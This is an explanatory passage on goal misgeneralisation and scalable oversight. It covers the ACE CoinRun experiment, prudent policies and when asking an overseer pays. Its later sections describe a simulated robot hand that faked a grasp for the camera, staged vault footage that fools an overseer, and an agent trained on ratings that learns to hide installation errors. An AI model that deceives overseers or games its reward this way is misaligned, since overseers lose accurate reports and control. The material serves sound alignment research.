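The prudent agent may have done worse partly because it had to leave the coin until last. Getting the coin ends the level, so to earn a reward under both candidates, an agent has to pass the coin, reach the right end and then come back. It can die or run out of time on the way. The two agents may also have differed in other ways, such as training time, which Armstrong and colleagues don't report for the prudent agent.

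### Two levels in which the behaviour differs

Two test levels show the difference between the standard agent and the ACE agent. In the first, the standard agent had the coin in view behind it but jumped at the right wall. In the same situation, the ACE agent went back and got the coin. This is good evidence that its goal had changed, because an agent whose only goal was to go right would have had no reason to turn around.

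The other level has monsters near the coin. The standard agent stayed on the left and never approached them, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin and finished the level before the monsters could reach it. Armstrong and colleagues explain that an agent whose goal is to reach the right end has to get past the monsters, but they no longer matter to an agent that has the coin.

This second case is less convincing. Standing still forever and dying both earn nothing under R0, so an agent that was good at pursuing R0 would at least have tried to get past. The standard agent's behaviour looks more like a lack of skill than the pursuit of a different goal. The coin was to the right of the character, so the ACE agent's jump also fits "go to the right".

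The experimenters chose both levels as illustrations, so the levels don't show how often the agents behave this way. Counting how often each agent turns back after passing a coin would help. The experimenters could also make the coin invisible, as Shah and colleagues did with their agent. If the ACE agent looks for the coin, its success rate should then fall to about that of the standard agent.

### Gaps in the evaluation

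The differences are too large to come from chance in the choice of test levels, but chance variation between training runs might explain some of them. Armstrong and colleagues give one success rate per agent and don't report how much it varies between runs.

They also changed two things at once. The ACE agent received a new reward function and practised on levels with a randomly placed coin, while the standard agent did neither. A fairer comparison would be with an agent retrained for 100,000 steps on the same levels using R0. The extra practice probably accounts for little of the gain, since it was so short and the levels differ mainly in where the coin is. But without that comparison, the size of the practice effect is unknown.

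No human actually made the choice, so 71.70% is the success rate if the human chooses correctly. Suppose an overseer picked R0 by mistake 10% of the time, and an agent retrained on R0 did as well as the standard agent. The average success rate would then be 0.9 × 71.70% + 0.1 × 59.13%, or about 70.4%. The drop is small only because the standard agent gets so many coins by accident. In a task where the wrong goal usually led to failure, the same error rate would reduce success much more.

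The largest gap in the results is that Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, which would serve as an upper limit. Without that score, it isn't clear how much of the remaining 28.30% is due to errors in R1, since some of the misses must come from ordinary deaths and coins that are hard to reach.

| Score of an agent trained on the true reward (hypothetical) | Share of the possible gain that ACE achieved |
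|---|---|
| 75% | 79% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 95% | 35% |

The share is ACE's gain of 12.57 points divided by the gap between the standard agent and the hypothetical one. If the true figure is 75%, R1 is almost as good as the real reward. If it is 95%, the agent still misses many coins it could have reached.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, did train an agent on the true reward in levels with a randomly placed coin. They plot its success rate without stating the number, and their training set-up may have differed from Aligned AI's, so their result can't fill this gap. Their results also suggest that such an agent's performance isn't an upper limit, because when they trained a program to switch between this agent and a standard one, the combination did better than this agent alone.

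Even a complete evaluation of CoinRun would cover one game with two candidates that are easy to tell apart in a picture. Armstrong and colleagues call it a good start, but also expect ACE to solve many other tests of goal misgeneralisation and write that it "could scale to a full solution". The experiment offers little support for that, because it doesn't test ACE with ten candidates or with goals that a picture can't show.

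### Claims and questions in 2023

Kahn (2023) covered the result for *Fortune* in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*. He reported Aligned AI's claim that ACE could make self-driving cars and robots much more reliable, with the caveat "if it holds up in real-world testing". The company had recently raised \$730,000 at a valuation of \$24 million. Its chief executive, Rebecca Gorman, said that a patent was pending and also saw uses for ACE in moderating social media.

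Kahn's account of the experiment differs from the paper in several places. He describes 59% as the score of the "previous best AI software", but it was the score of the standard agent that the experimenters trained for comparison. He also describes the baseline as taking random actions, but it only moved right.

The most important difference is that Kahn leaves out the human choice. He describes ACE as testing which of the two goals better accounts for the new data. This can't work in CoinRun, because the new levels contain no rewards, so nothing in them favours one goal over the other. A reader of the article would conclude that the agent had worked out the right goal by itself.

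Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half of the agent's 50 examples, and that the company wanted to reduce the number to zero, so that a system would find the right goal the first time it met something new. Kahn connects this to an Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The CoinRun procedure would not have helped there, because a car that meets an unfamiliar situation at speed would not have time to do what the agent did before anyone tested it, which was to explore new levels, take an answer from a human and train for another 100,000 steps.

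Readers of the company's own announcement asked more basic questions. One simply wanted to know what ACE was.

Another person asked how anyone could know that the algorithm had separated expression from colour in a demonstration with faces, where every smiling face in the labelled data had a bar of one colour under it and every frowning face a bar of another. The same question applies to CoinRun. Armstrong and colleagues state that R0 and R1 "corresponded" to the two goals, but don't report how often either function gave the right score. They could have checked this by labelling a few hundred frames by hand. The success rates are only indirect evidence, since they depend on the agent's skill as well as R1's accuracy.

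One reader doubted that the problem matters for advanced AI. The reader argued that a system capable of doing science would notice that its past rewards fit two hypotheses and would run an experiment to find out which is right, either by trying each goal or by asking a human. A system that couldn't do this would be too limited to be very dangerous. But trying each goal teaches the system nothing in an environment without rewards, so it would have to ask a human. The reader also assumed that a capable system would treat its goal as a hypothesis about what people want, but a system trained to pursue R0 might understand that its developers wanted R1 and still pursue R0.

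Armstrong and colleagues write in a footnote that the agent will "ultimately" be able to select the right reward function itself, and leave this for later papers. The agent would need some further assumption to do this. For measurement tampering, Daniels and colleagues assumed that the right candidate is the more pessimistic of the two, but CoinRun has no such asymmetry between candidates.

### Later work on the same problem

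No independent replication of the CoinRun result seems to have appeared by October 2026, and Daniels and colleagues did not return to the game.

*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes a related method for a maze game in which the agent has to find a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese is always in or near the upper right corner, and in the test it can be anywhere. A language model takes the overseer's place, and its preferences serve to train a reward function $\mathcal{R}$. The agent then continues training on the original mazes with a mixture of this and the true reward $R$:

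$$R' = \lambda\,\mathcal{R} + (1-\lambda)\,R$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the learned reward function. The true reward limits the damage from errors in $\mathcal{R}$, a protection the ACE agent didn't have. But this only works where the true reward is available, and that reward does little to distinguish the two goals if the cheese is always in the corner.

Trinh and colleagues let a standard CoinRun agent ask for help during testing. The agent trained on the true reward stood in for the human expert and chose the next action whenever asked. Unlike a choice between R0 and R1, this help determines only the next move and leaves the agent's goal unchanged. In tests on 1,000 levels, asking for help when unsure of the next action always led to more coins than never asking. However, the agent asked mostly after it had reached the right wall, and rarely when it came across the coin. Asking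 at random times worked better than asking when unsure.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. One received the game's images and asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other received only the standard agent's internal representation. It asked less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. The standard agent's network apparently had no representation of the coin, which it had never needed to collect rewards.

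If Aligned AI's agent started with the same blind spot, it had to learn to see the coin during its 100,000 steps of retraining. This may explain some of the coins it missed, even if R1 recognised them all.

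## Whether to ask, and how to act without an answer

Instead of asking which of two candidate reward functions is right, an agent can look for a prudent policy, one that does acceptably under both. Armstrong and colleagues' prudent CoinRun agent got the coin in 65.42% of levels without any answer from a human. Asking is worthwhile only if acting on the answer does better than the prudent policy, after allowing for the chance that the answer is wrong.

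### Three prudent policies

For a policy $\pi$, write $V_i(\pi)$ for its expected total score under candidate $R_i$, and $V_i^*$ for the highest score that any policy could get under that candidate. The simplest prudent policy maximises the average:

$$\tfrac12\big[V_0(\pi)+V_1(\pi)\big]$$

The normalised average first turns each score into a share of the best possible score, so that a candidate with large numbers doesn't count for more:

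$$\tfrac12\left[\frac{V_0(\pi)}{V_0^*}+\frac{V_1(\pi)}{V_1^*}\right]$$

The worst-case rule maximises the lower of the two shares:

$$\min\left(\frac{V_0(\pi)}{V_0^*},\ \frac{V_1(\pi)}{V_1^*}\right)$$

Suppose that a delivery robot trained on roads where the fastest route was also the smoothest. Its data fit a reward function for speed, which runs from 0 to 100, and another for the condition of the parcel, which runs from 0 to 1. In a new town, it has to choose between three routes:

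| Route | Speed | Parcel | Average | Normalised average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and rough | 100 | 0.1 | 50.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| In between | 70 | 0.7 | 35.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Slow and smooth | 20 | 1 | 10.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The fast route scores highest under the plain average, but only because speed has the larger scale. The normalised average corrects for this, and the route in between scores highest.

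The normalised average goes wrong when there is no good compromise. If the route in between scored only 50 and 0.5, its normalised average would fall to 0.50, and the robot would take the slow route. This is risky because the slow route earns only a fifth of the possible score if the developers wanted speed. The worst-case rule would still pick the route in between.

But the worst-case rule ignores how likely each candidate is. Suppose the robot has good evidence that the parcel matters, and gives the candidate that values it a probability of 99%. The slow route then has an expected share of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.992, against 0.70 for the route in between, yet the worst-case rule still picks the route in between. The rule also fails if a single absurd candidate rewards only standing still, because every route then has a worst case of 0 and the rule can't choose between them. An agent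 that forms dozens of candidates is more likely to include one like that.

The worst-case rule can apply at each step instead of over the whole task, by rewarding the agent with the lower of the two candidates' scores for that step. This doesn't work in CoinRun once the coin is no longer at the right end, because no single situation scores under both R0 and R1. The lower score is then always 0, so the agent has nothing to learn from. Over a whole level, the agent can still satisfy both candidates by going to the end and coming back for the coin.

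That plan has its own drawback. For example, an agent standing next to the coin might have a 70% chance of reaching the right end alive and then a 50% chance of getting back.

| Plan | Expected R0 | Expected R1 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coin, which ends the level | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Go to the end, then come back | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.525 | 0.35 |

Under both prudent rules, the agent walks past the coin. If the developers wanted the coin, the agent has given up certain success for a 35% chance of success.

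### When asking pays

Let $G$ be the payoff of acting on the right candidate, $B$ the payoff of acting on the wrong one, and $S$ the payoff of the prudent policy. Let $c$ be the cost of asking and $p$ the probability that the overseer picks the right candidate. An agent that always obeys the answer does better by asking if $pG+(1-p)B-c>S$, which is the same as

$$p>\frac{S+c-B}{G-B}$$

For CoinRun, the agent trained on R1 gives $G$ = 71.70 and the prudent agent gives $S$ = 65.42. No one retrained an agent on R0, so the standard agent's 59.13 stands in for $B$. If asking carries no penalty, the overseer's break-even accuracy is 6.29 ÷ 12.57, or 50.0%. On these figures, asking gives a higher average than acting prudently if the overseer is better than chance.

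The break-even point is sensitive to the inputs. An agent retrained on R0 might walk past more coins than the standard agent. If it got only 50% of the coins, the break-even point would rise to 71%. If the prudent agent had scored just two points higher in another training run, the break-even point would rise to 66%. The calculation also assumes that R0 or R1 is the intended reward function, that only coins matter, and that every missed coin is equally bad.

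The overseer has to be much more reliable when a wrong choice would be a disaster. Suppose that acting on the right candidate is worth 10, acting prudently is worth 8, and acting on the wrong candidate is worth −100. Asking then matches prudence only if the overseer is right about 98.2% of the time (108 ÷ 110). With an overseer who is right 90% of the time, the average payoff falls to −1. Even a perfect overseer adds only 2 points to the payoff from prudence, and if asking lowers the payoff by 1 point, the overseer has to be right about 99.1% of the time to break even.

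The formula is too strict in one respect, because an agent doesn't have to obey every answer. It can ask two people, act on their answer if they agree, and stay prudent if they don't. Suppose each of them is right 90% of the time and they err independently:

| Outcome | Probability | Payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 10 | 8.10 |
| They disagree | 18% | 8 | 1.44 |
| Both wrong | 1% | −100 | −1.00 |
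| Total | | | 8.54 |

This beats prudence even though neither overseer alone comes close to the 98.2% threshold, because the threshold applies to the agent's confidence after hearing all the answers, which is 98.8% when both agree. If asking is free and the agent judges the overseers' reliability correctly, asking can't lower its expected payoff, because it can ignore the answer. But if the two overseers share half of their mistakes, as when a misleading picture fools everyone, the same rule averages only about 4 points. The agent would then do better not to ask, or at least not to act on the answers.

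### Noticing that a question is needed: the game "Humans"

An agent with only one learned reward function can't use disagreement between candidates to decide when to ask a human. It needs some other sign that its reward function may be wrong. In 2026, Stuart Armstrong looked for such a sign in an experiment with a simple game called "Humans".

People enter the screen from the left, and the player has to get them past blocks and off the right side before they die. One command makes the person in front drill through the next block. The other makes that person explode, which clears some blocks but also kills anyone nearby. A large frowning face then appears to mark this as a mistake. A yellow bar at the top of the screen grows whenever someone gets out safely. The intended reward is the number of people saved.

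A human played several levels well, with each rescue labelled as a reward. The agent learned a reward function, $R_p$, from the ten frames before and the ten frames after each rescue. $R_p$ was almost perfectly accurate on further recordings of the same kind.

However, $R_p$ had mostly learned to recognise the growing bar. It responded far more readily to doctored frames in which the bar grew and nobody got out than to frames in which someone got out and the bar stayed still. This made no difference in the recordings, where the two always happened together. But the frowning face is yellow and covers the score bar, and it triggered $R_p$ much more strongly than a real rescue did. The face triggered $R_p$ in every training run, while the explosion itself did so in only some. An agent trained to maximise $R_p$ repeatedly pressed "explode" and killed everyone it should have saved.

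To detect the problem, Armstrong compared high-scoring frames from the human's recordings with high-scoring frames from the agent's play. He split each kind into levels 0 to 9 and levels 10 to 19, with about 400 images in each group. A classifier learned to tell the human's frames from the agent's on its first pass through the data, but took longer to tell the two sets of levels apart. The agent's way of scoring therefore differed from the human's more than the two sets of levels differed from each other.

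This comparison with the levels matters because a good enough classifier can separate almost any two sets of pictures. Even a large difference doesn't show that something is wrong, only that the agent has something to ask about. An agent that had found a new and better way to save people would also produce unfamiliar high-scoring frames.

At this point the agent could have shown a human both kinds of frame and asked whether both deserve a reward. Anyone who knew the aim of the game would have said the explosions don't. Armstrong left the question out to see how far the agent could get alone.

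### Correcting the reward without asking

The agent instead assumed that the suspicious frames should score low. It added them to the training data with low-scoring labels and learned a corrected reward function, $R_c$. An agent trained on $R_c$ pressed "drill" all the time, which is nearly the best policy in this game. The classifier could not easily distinguish this agent's high-scoring frames from those in the human's recordings.

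Armstrong then treated $R_p$ and $R_c$ as two candidates and tried several prudent mixtures. The worst-case rule worked well whether applied to each moment or to the whole game. The normalised average depended heavily on the weights.

Suppose, for example, that saving everyone earns the full score under $R_c$ but only 0.2 of it under $R_p$, because a rescue triggers $R_p$ much less than a frowning face does. Blowing everyone up earns the full score under $R_p$ and nothing under $R_c$.

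| Rule | Blow everyone up | Save everyone | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_p$ alone | 1.00 | 0.20 | killed everyone |
| Normalised average, $R_p$ counts double | 0.67 | 0.47 | disastrous |
| Normalised average, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.60 | in between, and unstable |
| Normalised average, $R_c$ counts double | 0.33 | 0.73 | almost as good as $R_c$ |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.20 | close to the best possible |
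| $R_c$ alone | 0 | 1.00 | close to the best possible |

With equal weights, saving people scores only slightly higher than killing them, and the agent learns to cause explosions much more easily. This may be why the results varied so much between training runs. The worst-case rule avoids the problem because an explosion gets no reward under $R_c$, however high it scores under $R_p$. The rule still relies on $R_c$ being roughly right. If both candidates had rewarded the frowning face, every rule in the table would have led to explosions.

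A reader of Armstrong's account copied the code and tested whether $R_c$ had learned what a rescue is. The test suggests it hadn't. The response to a growing bar with nobody saved was 0.578 under $R_p$ and 0.597 under $R_c$, so the correction hardly changed it. The response to a rescue with a frozen bar stayed near zero under both. These results held for any number of added low-scoring frames from 0 to 720, the number in the original experiment. No one has reviewed the test, but the reader published the code.

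The reader's explanation is that the extra frames all came from actual play, in which a rescue always moves the bar. Labelling those frames as bad can remove one way of cheating, but it can't distinguish a rescue from the bar's movement. The agent's behaviour improved anyway, probably because the game has only two commands, so drilling was the only option left once explosions no longer earned reward. In a game with more options, the agent might have found another way to make the bar grow.

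The reader had more success adding doctored frames that showed a rescue with the bar frozen and were labelled as high-scoring. As few as 40 of them made the reward function start responding to rescues without the bar. They also reduced its response to the bar alone from 0.516 to 0.191, even though none of them showed the bar alone.

This also affects what the agent should ask. A human who rejected the explosions would have given the agent the same labels it gave itself, which would probably have led to the same flawed $R_c$. It would have been more useful to ask the human to compare a rescue where the bar stays frozen with a case where the bar grows but nobody is saved. The agent would have had to invent these distinguishing situations, because they never occur in the game.

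### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Developers who can supply correct rewards in new situations may not need to ask anything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimax-regret training for this case. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. In minimax-regret training, a second program keeps choosing the levels on which the agent has the most regret, meaning the largest gap between its score and the best possible score. The agent tries to make that gap as small as it can:

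$$\min_\pi\ \max_\theta\ \big[V^*(\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is a level, $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected score of policy $\pi$ on that level, and $V^*(\theta)$ is the best expected score possible on it. A prudent policy guards against the worst candidate reward function, while minimax-regret training uses one reward function and guards against the worst level.

Suppose the coin is away from the right end in 1% of training levels, and no level is worth more than 1 point. Ordinary training may never correct a policy that always goes right, because its average loss is so small. But the policy's regret can be as high as 1 on a level where it misses the coin. The second program would keep choosing such levels until the agent learned to get the coin.

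Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works if the training does. A policy that pursues the intended goal perfectly has a regret of 0 on every level, so 0 is the best achievable result. A policy that comes within ε of it loses at most ε on any level, and therefore on any mix of levels it meets later. (The simple version of the proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level.)

Their experiments only partly support this. In a maze where a mouse usually finds its cheese in one corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, about a tenth of what ordinary training needed. The most powerful version succeeded in all three of their games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. But it had an unrealistic advantage because it calculated the best possible score for each level exactly.

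A more realistic version estimates the best possible score from the highest score the agent has reached on that level. This failed in a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests. On the distinguishing levels, chests were rare and the agent rarely scored well by luck. The estimates were therefore too low, so the regret looked small, and the second program passed over the levels that mattered most. In that game, one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training.

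When the original training levels included no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if the second program could create them by editing levels. Either way, it needs the true reward on those levels. If the game gave rewards according to R0, an agent that ran to the right would have no regret on any level, wherever the coin was. Minimax-regret training therefore can't replace the overseer on CoinRun's unlabelled levels.

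One could combine the methods by first asking the overseer and then using R1 to calculate the regret. But errors in R1 might then do more harm than usual. If R1 wrongly gave a high score to something in a level, the agent would appear to have large regret there, and the second program would keep choosing that level.

### Asking what to do next

Sometimes developers can't reach any distinguishing level before they deploy the agent. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest an approach from Trinh and colleagues, in which the deployed agent asks a mentor what to do next.

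Here too, the agent has to notice when to ask. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of how unsure the agent was about its next move, and used its behaviour in training to set the thresholds for asking. At one setting, the agent asked whenever its preferred action was less probable than in 80% of training steps. The five measures did about equally well, but most requests came too late, when the agent was at the right wall.

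They then used an anomaly detector, a network that learns what ordinary observations look like and flags unusual ones. When it used the game's images, it did barely better than the measures of uncertainty, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better with the agent's internal representation of the game, but only about as well as asking at random. Its requests had no visible connection with the coin.

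Armstrong's classifier had an easier task because it used only high-scoring frames, which excluded most of the irrelevant variation in the game. But those frames were available only after the agent had learned to blow people up. A similar check in CoinRun would flag a character at the right wall with no coin there, and by that point the mentor's help usually came too late. Warnings this late are acceptable in a simulator but not for a car on a real road.

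Choosing actions for the agent also takes far more of the mentor's time than choosing a reward function. If a level lasts 300 steps and the agent asks on 10% of them, it makes 30 requests per level, or 30,000 over the 1,000 test levels. Trinh and colleagues did not subtract a penalty for these requests, and instead compared methods that asked equally often. However, a wrong answer about an action usually does less damage than a wrong choice between R0 and R1. Asking for actions may therefore suit an agent that rarely meets anything new and can safely wait for a reply.

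Much the same group later studied the problem more generally. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a set of test environments with simulated experts. An agent has to decide when to act alone and when to hand over control to an expert, and it has no contact with the expert during training.

### Choosing with no human answer

An agent can't work out from this data alone whether its developers want R0 or R1, although Armstrong and colleagues expect that agents will eventually be able to choose by themselves. Suppose two teams of developers use the same program, the same training levels and the same unlabelled levels, but one team wants its agent to get the coin and the other wants it to reach the right end. The labelled rewards are identical because the coin is always at the right end in the training levels, and the unlabelled levels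 have no rewards. The two agents therefore receive the same data, so any method that chooses R1 for one team also chooses it for the other. A method that chooses at random does no better, since its success rates for the two teams always add up to 100%.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. If $D$ stands for all the data, then

$$\frac{P(R_1\mid D)}{P(R_0\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid R_1)}{P(D\mid R_0)}\times\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_0)}$$

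The data are equally likely under both candidates, so the first fraction on the right is 1. The data therefore don't change the odds, and the agent's choice between the candidates depends only on what it assumed beforehand.

| Assumption | Choice in CoinRun |
|---|---|
| The intended goal is the easiest to learn | probably R0 |
| The intended reward function says "no" whenever candidates disagree | reward only the coin and the right end together |
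| Whatever the agent learned first is a way of cheating | R1 or "both together", if it learned R0 first |
| Developers want what people usually want in such games | R1 |

Answering "no" whenever the candidates disagree made sense in Daniels and colleagues' work on tampered sensors, but in CoinRun it would leave the agent with no rewards once the coin has moved.

The corrected reward function in "Humans" depends on the assumption that whatever the agent learned first is a way of cheating, so the method rejects whichever goal came first. An agent that had learned R0 first would collect high-scoring frames at the right wall with no coin nearby. Since these look unlike anything in training, it would relabel them as bad, which leaves R1 or "both together". An agent that had learned R1 first would collect frames of coins in the middle of a level, relabel those as bad, and end up with R0 or "both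 together". The method gave a good result in "Humans" because the first goal happened to be wrong.

The agent could also extend its goal gradually by labelling the new situations it is most sure about, training on them, and repeating. One critic objected, in an online discussion, that this can't create information. If the agent records that it is only 99% sure of each new label, it learns nothing that the original data didn't already imply. If it treats the labels as certain, mistakes accumulate, and after 100 independent labels there is only a 37% chance that all of them are right. One of the people who had described the procedure replied that they also doubted it could work, and had raised it only to cast doubt on any algorithm that promises to generalise both widely and safely. They added that the objection isn't quite conclusive, because the original data might contain enough information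 and the repetition could slowly extract it. Even then, the procedure couldn't help choose between R0 and R1, which fit the original data equally well.

The assumption about what people usually want is the most promising of the four. A system that had read a lot about video games would know that players normally collect coins, and most developers would be happy with its choice. But that knowledge also comes from humans, and the system would be using what other people wrote in place of an answer from this overseer. It would fail the team that wanted the right end.

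## When the overseer cannot see which goal was met

An overseer who knows exactly what they want and studies both examples carefully can still pick the wrong candidate if the examples leave out the fact that matters. Asking more people reduces random error, but it doesn't help here because they all see the same incomplete examples. The case of the monster next to the coin was different, because the overseer saw everything relevant but misjudged what it meant.

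### The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example, a system built with DeepMind. A person watched two short video clips of an agent and picked the one closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward function to these choices, trained the agent on it, and then showed the person new pairs of clips. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time.

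In another task, a simulated robot had to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on camera. The evaluators approved, so the learned reward function favoured the pose.

The evaluators could not tell whether the robot had met the goal "grasp the object" or only "look from this camera as if you are grasping it", because the flat video gave them too little sense of depth. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made distances easy to judge. But the developers could add the right lines only because they had already noticed that depth was hard to see in the clips.

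### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a harder case. An AI system controls the equipment in a building that protects a diamond. One model predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage people would like.

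Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show old footage, and the result would look just like success.

Suppose the agent forms two candidate reward functions, one that rewards a diamond being present and one that rewards a diamond appearing on camera. Both can use all the prediction model's inferences, but the overseer sees only the camera image.

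| Situation | Diamond there | Diamond on camera | What the overseer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | 1 | 1 | a diamond |
| Diamond gone, camera working | 0 | 0 | an empty pedestal |
| Diamond gone, camera showing old footage | 0 | 1 | a diamond |
| Diamond safe, camera broken | 1 | 0 | a black screen |

If the agent shows the highest-scoring example for each candidate reward function, the overseer may see the same picture twice. The overseer can then only guess, so the answer gives the agent no information, no matter how many people it asks.

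Choosing the examples with the largest score difference, which solved a similar problem in CoinRun, makes things worse here. The candidates disagree only where the camera is misleading, so this method selects pictures that mislead the overseer. The example for "diamond there" is the black screen, and the example for "diamond on camera" is the old footage. An overseer who wants to keep the diamond will pick the picture with a diamond in it, and the agent will train on the wrong candidate.

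An overseer can also rate a staged picture above an honest one from a working camera. Suppose the real vault is dim, and the overseer thinks there is a 70% chance that the blurry object on the pedestal is the diamond. A sharp, well-lit fake might raise that estimate to 95%. The more plans a system searches for the best-looking footage, the more likely it is to find one that produces such a fake, even if nothing in the system aims to mislead the overseer.

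If asked in words, any overseer would say at once that the diamond should be in the vault, not only on the screen. But the candidates are two unlabeled neural networks, and the pictures don't show which one rewards which outcome.

### What the overseer's ratings measure

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a theory of this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward function on many human comparisons, as in the robot-hand experiment. Let $s$ be everything that happens in one attempt at a task, $O(s)$ the part the overseer sees, and $G(s)$ the true total score. After seeing $o$, the overseer gives each possible course of events $s'$ a probability $B(s'\mid o)$. Their rating is the average score under these beliefs:

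$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the overseer sees everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, when events fully determine what the overseer sees, it therefore trains the agent to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, however many comparisons it collects. The gap between the two has a name in each direction:

$$E^+(s)=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)),\qquad E^-(s)=\max(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

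Compared with the truly best policy, an agent shows deceptive inflation if its average rating and its average overestimation error $E^+$ are both higher. It shows overjustification if it reduces the underestimation error $E^-$ in a way that lowers its true score. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending the whole weekly meeting on a detailed account of last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss the next steps. An agent can meet either definition without intending to.

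In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which earns 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The overseer reads only a log. If the agent suppresses error messages, a failed installation leaves the same log as stopping after the driver. Hiding a failure loses an extra point because the overseer would object if they knew.

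Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and an overseer who sees no message about CUDA thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. They rate that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| Plan | True average score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0 | 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 |

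Training on the ratings leads the agent to hide its errors. The overseer overestimates this plan by 1.5 points on average, even though they answer every question carefully.

A more suspicious overseer would rate silence lower. If they assign probability $h$ to a hidden failure, the silent log is worth $1-6h$ to them, while an open failure is worth −4. The agent therefore stops benefiting from hiding failures once $h$ exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. For an agent that always tries CUDA and always hides its errors, the right value of $h$ is 100%, because silence always means failure. An overseer who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would give the right ratings on average, but both conditions are hard to meet.

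An overseer's suspicion can also lead the agent to choose a worse plan. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the overseer's suspicion is 90%. The best plan is to stop after the driver, for 1 point, but the overseer rates the resulting log at −4.4. Attempting the installation with errors visible averages −2.5 in both true reward and ratings, and attempting it with errors hidden is rated about −2.9. Training therefore leads the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail in order to show that it isn't hiding anything, a fault called overjustification. Lang and colleagues prove that if no policy is both top-rated and truly optimal, the agent must show at least one of the two faults.

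### What unlimited answers leave open

Developers who knew exactly what the overseer believes after each log could correct for it, but sometimes only in part. Take any function $G'$ that averages to zero under every belief the overseer might form:

$$\sum_{s}B(s\mid o)\,G'(s)=0\quad\text{for every } o$$

Adding $G'$ to the true scores changes none of the overseer's ratings, so it changes none of their choices. If some reward function could produce such a $G'$ that is not zero everywhere, no number of answers can determine the intended scores. Otherwise, the answers determine the scores up to a constant, which does not affect the best policy.

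In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The true reward is 10 points in each case. If the overseer thinks both cases are equally likely, an alternative reward of 110 for success with suppression and −90 for success without it has the same average, so the overseer would give the same answers under either reward. An agent trained on the alternative reward would always suppress errors.

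In the paper's other example, the value of the outcome the overseer cannot see can be worked out. The agent installs the programming language Python and then perhaps NumPy, an add-on that leaves no message when it installs successfully. A silent log could mean that the agent stopped early or that it succeeded. However, the overseer's answers about other logs reveal what stopping early is worth. If that is 1 point, and an overseer who thinks both explanations equally likely rates the silent log at 3.5, a quiet success must be worth 6.

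Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated overseer whose beliefs they knew exactly. It led to the best policy in three of four cases, while ordinary RLHF did so in none. The correction failed in the fourth case because of the remaining ambiguity. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, since their theory predicted ambiguity there too.

Nobody who watches a vault assigns a probability to every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe a belief as a list of features and how strongly the overseer thinks each is present. The overseer's rating adds up the value of each feature multiplied by its believed strength. For the vault, two features are enough:

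| What the overseer sees | Believed "there" | Believed "on camera" | What the rating reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage of a diamond, real or staged | 1 | 1 | the value of both together |
| An empty pedestal | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Staged footage, with an explanation of the trick | 0 | 1 | the value of "on camera" alone |

The first two rows give only the sum of the two values, so an overseer who cares about the diamond looks the same as one who cares about the picture. The third row distinguishes them, because if the overseer sees no value in footage they know to be staged, all the value must come from the diamond. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the overseer's beliefs about the examples, taken together, cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

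The same approach would have helped with the robot hand if the developers had known that the evaluators mistakenly believed they were seeing a grasp. They could then have credited the approval to grasping rather than to a hand in front of an object. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large AI models as a stand-in for the features people think in, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this. Lang and colleagues show that, at least when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred scores.

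### Why perfect training feedback is not enough

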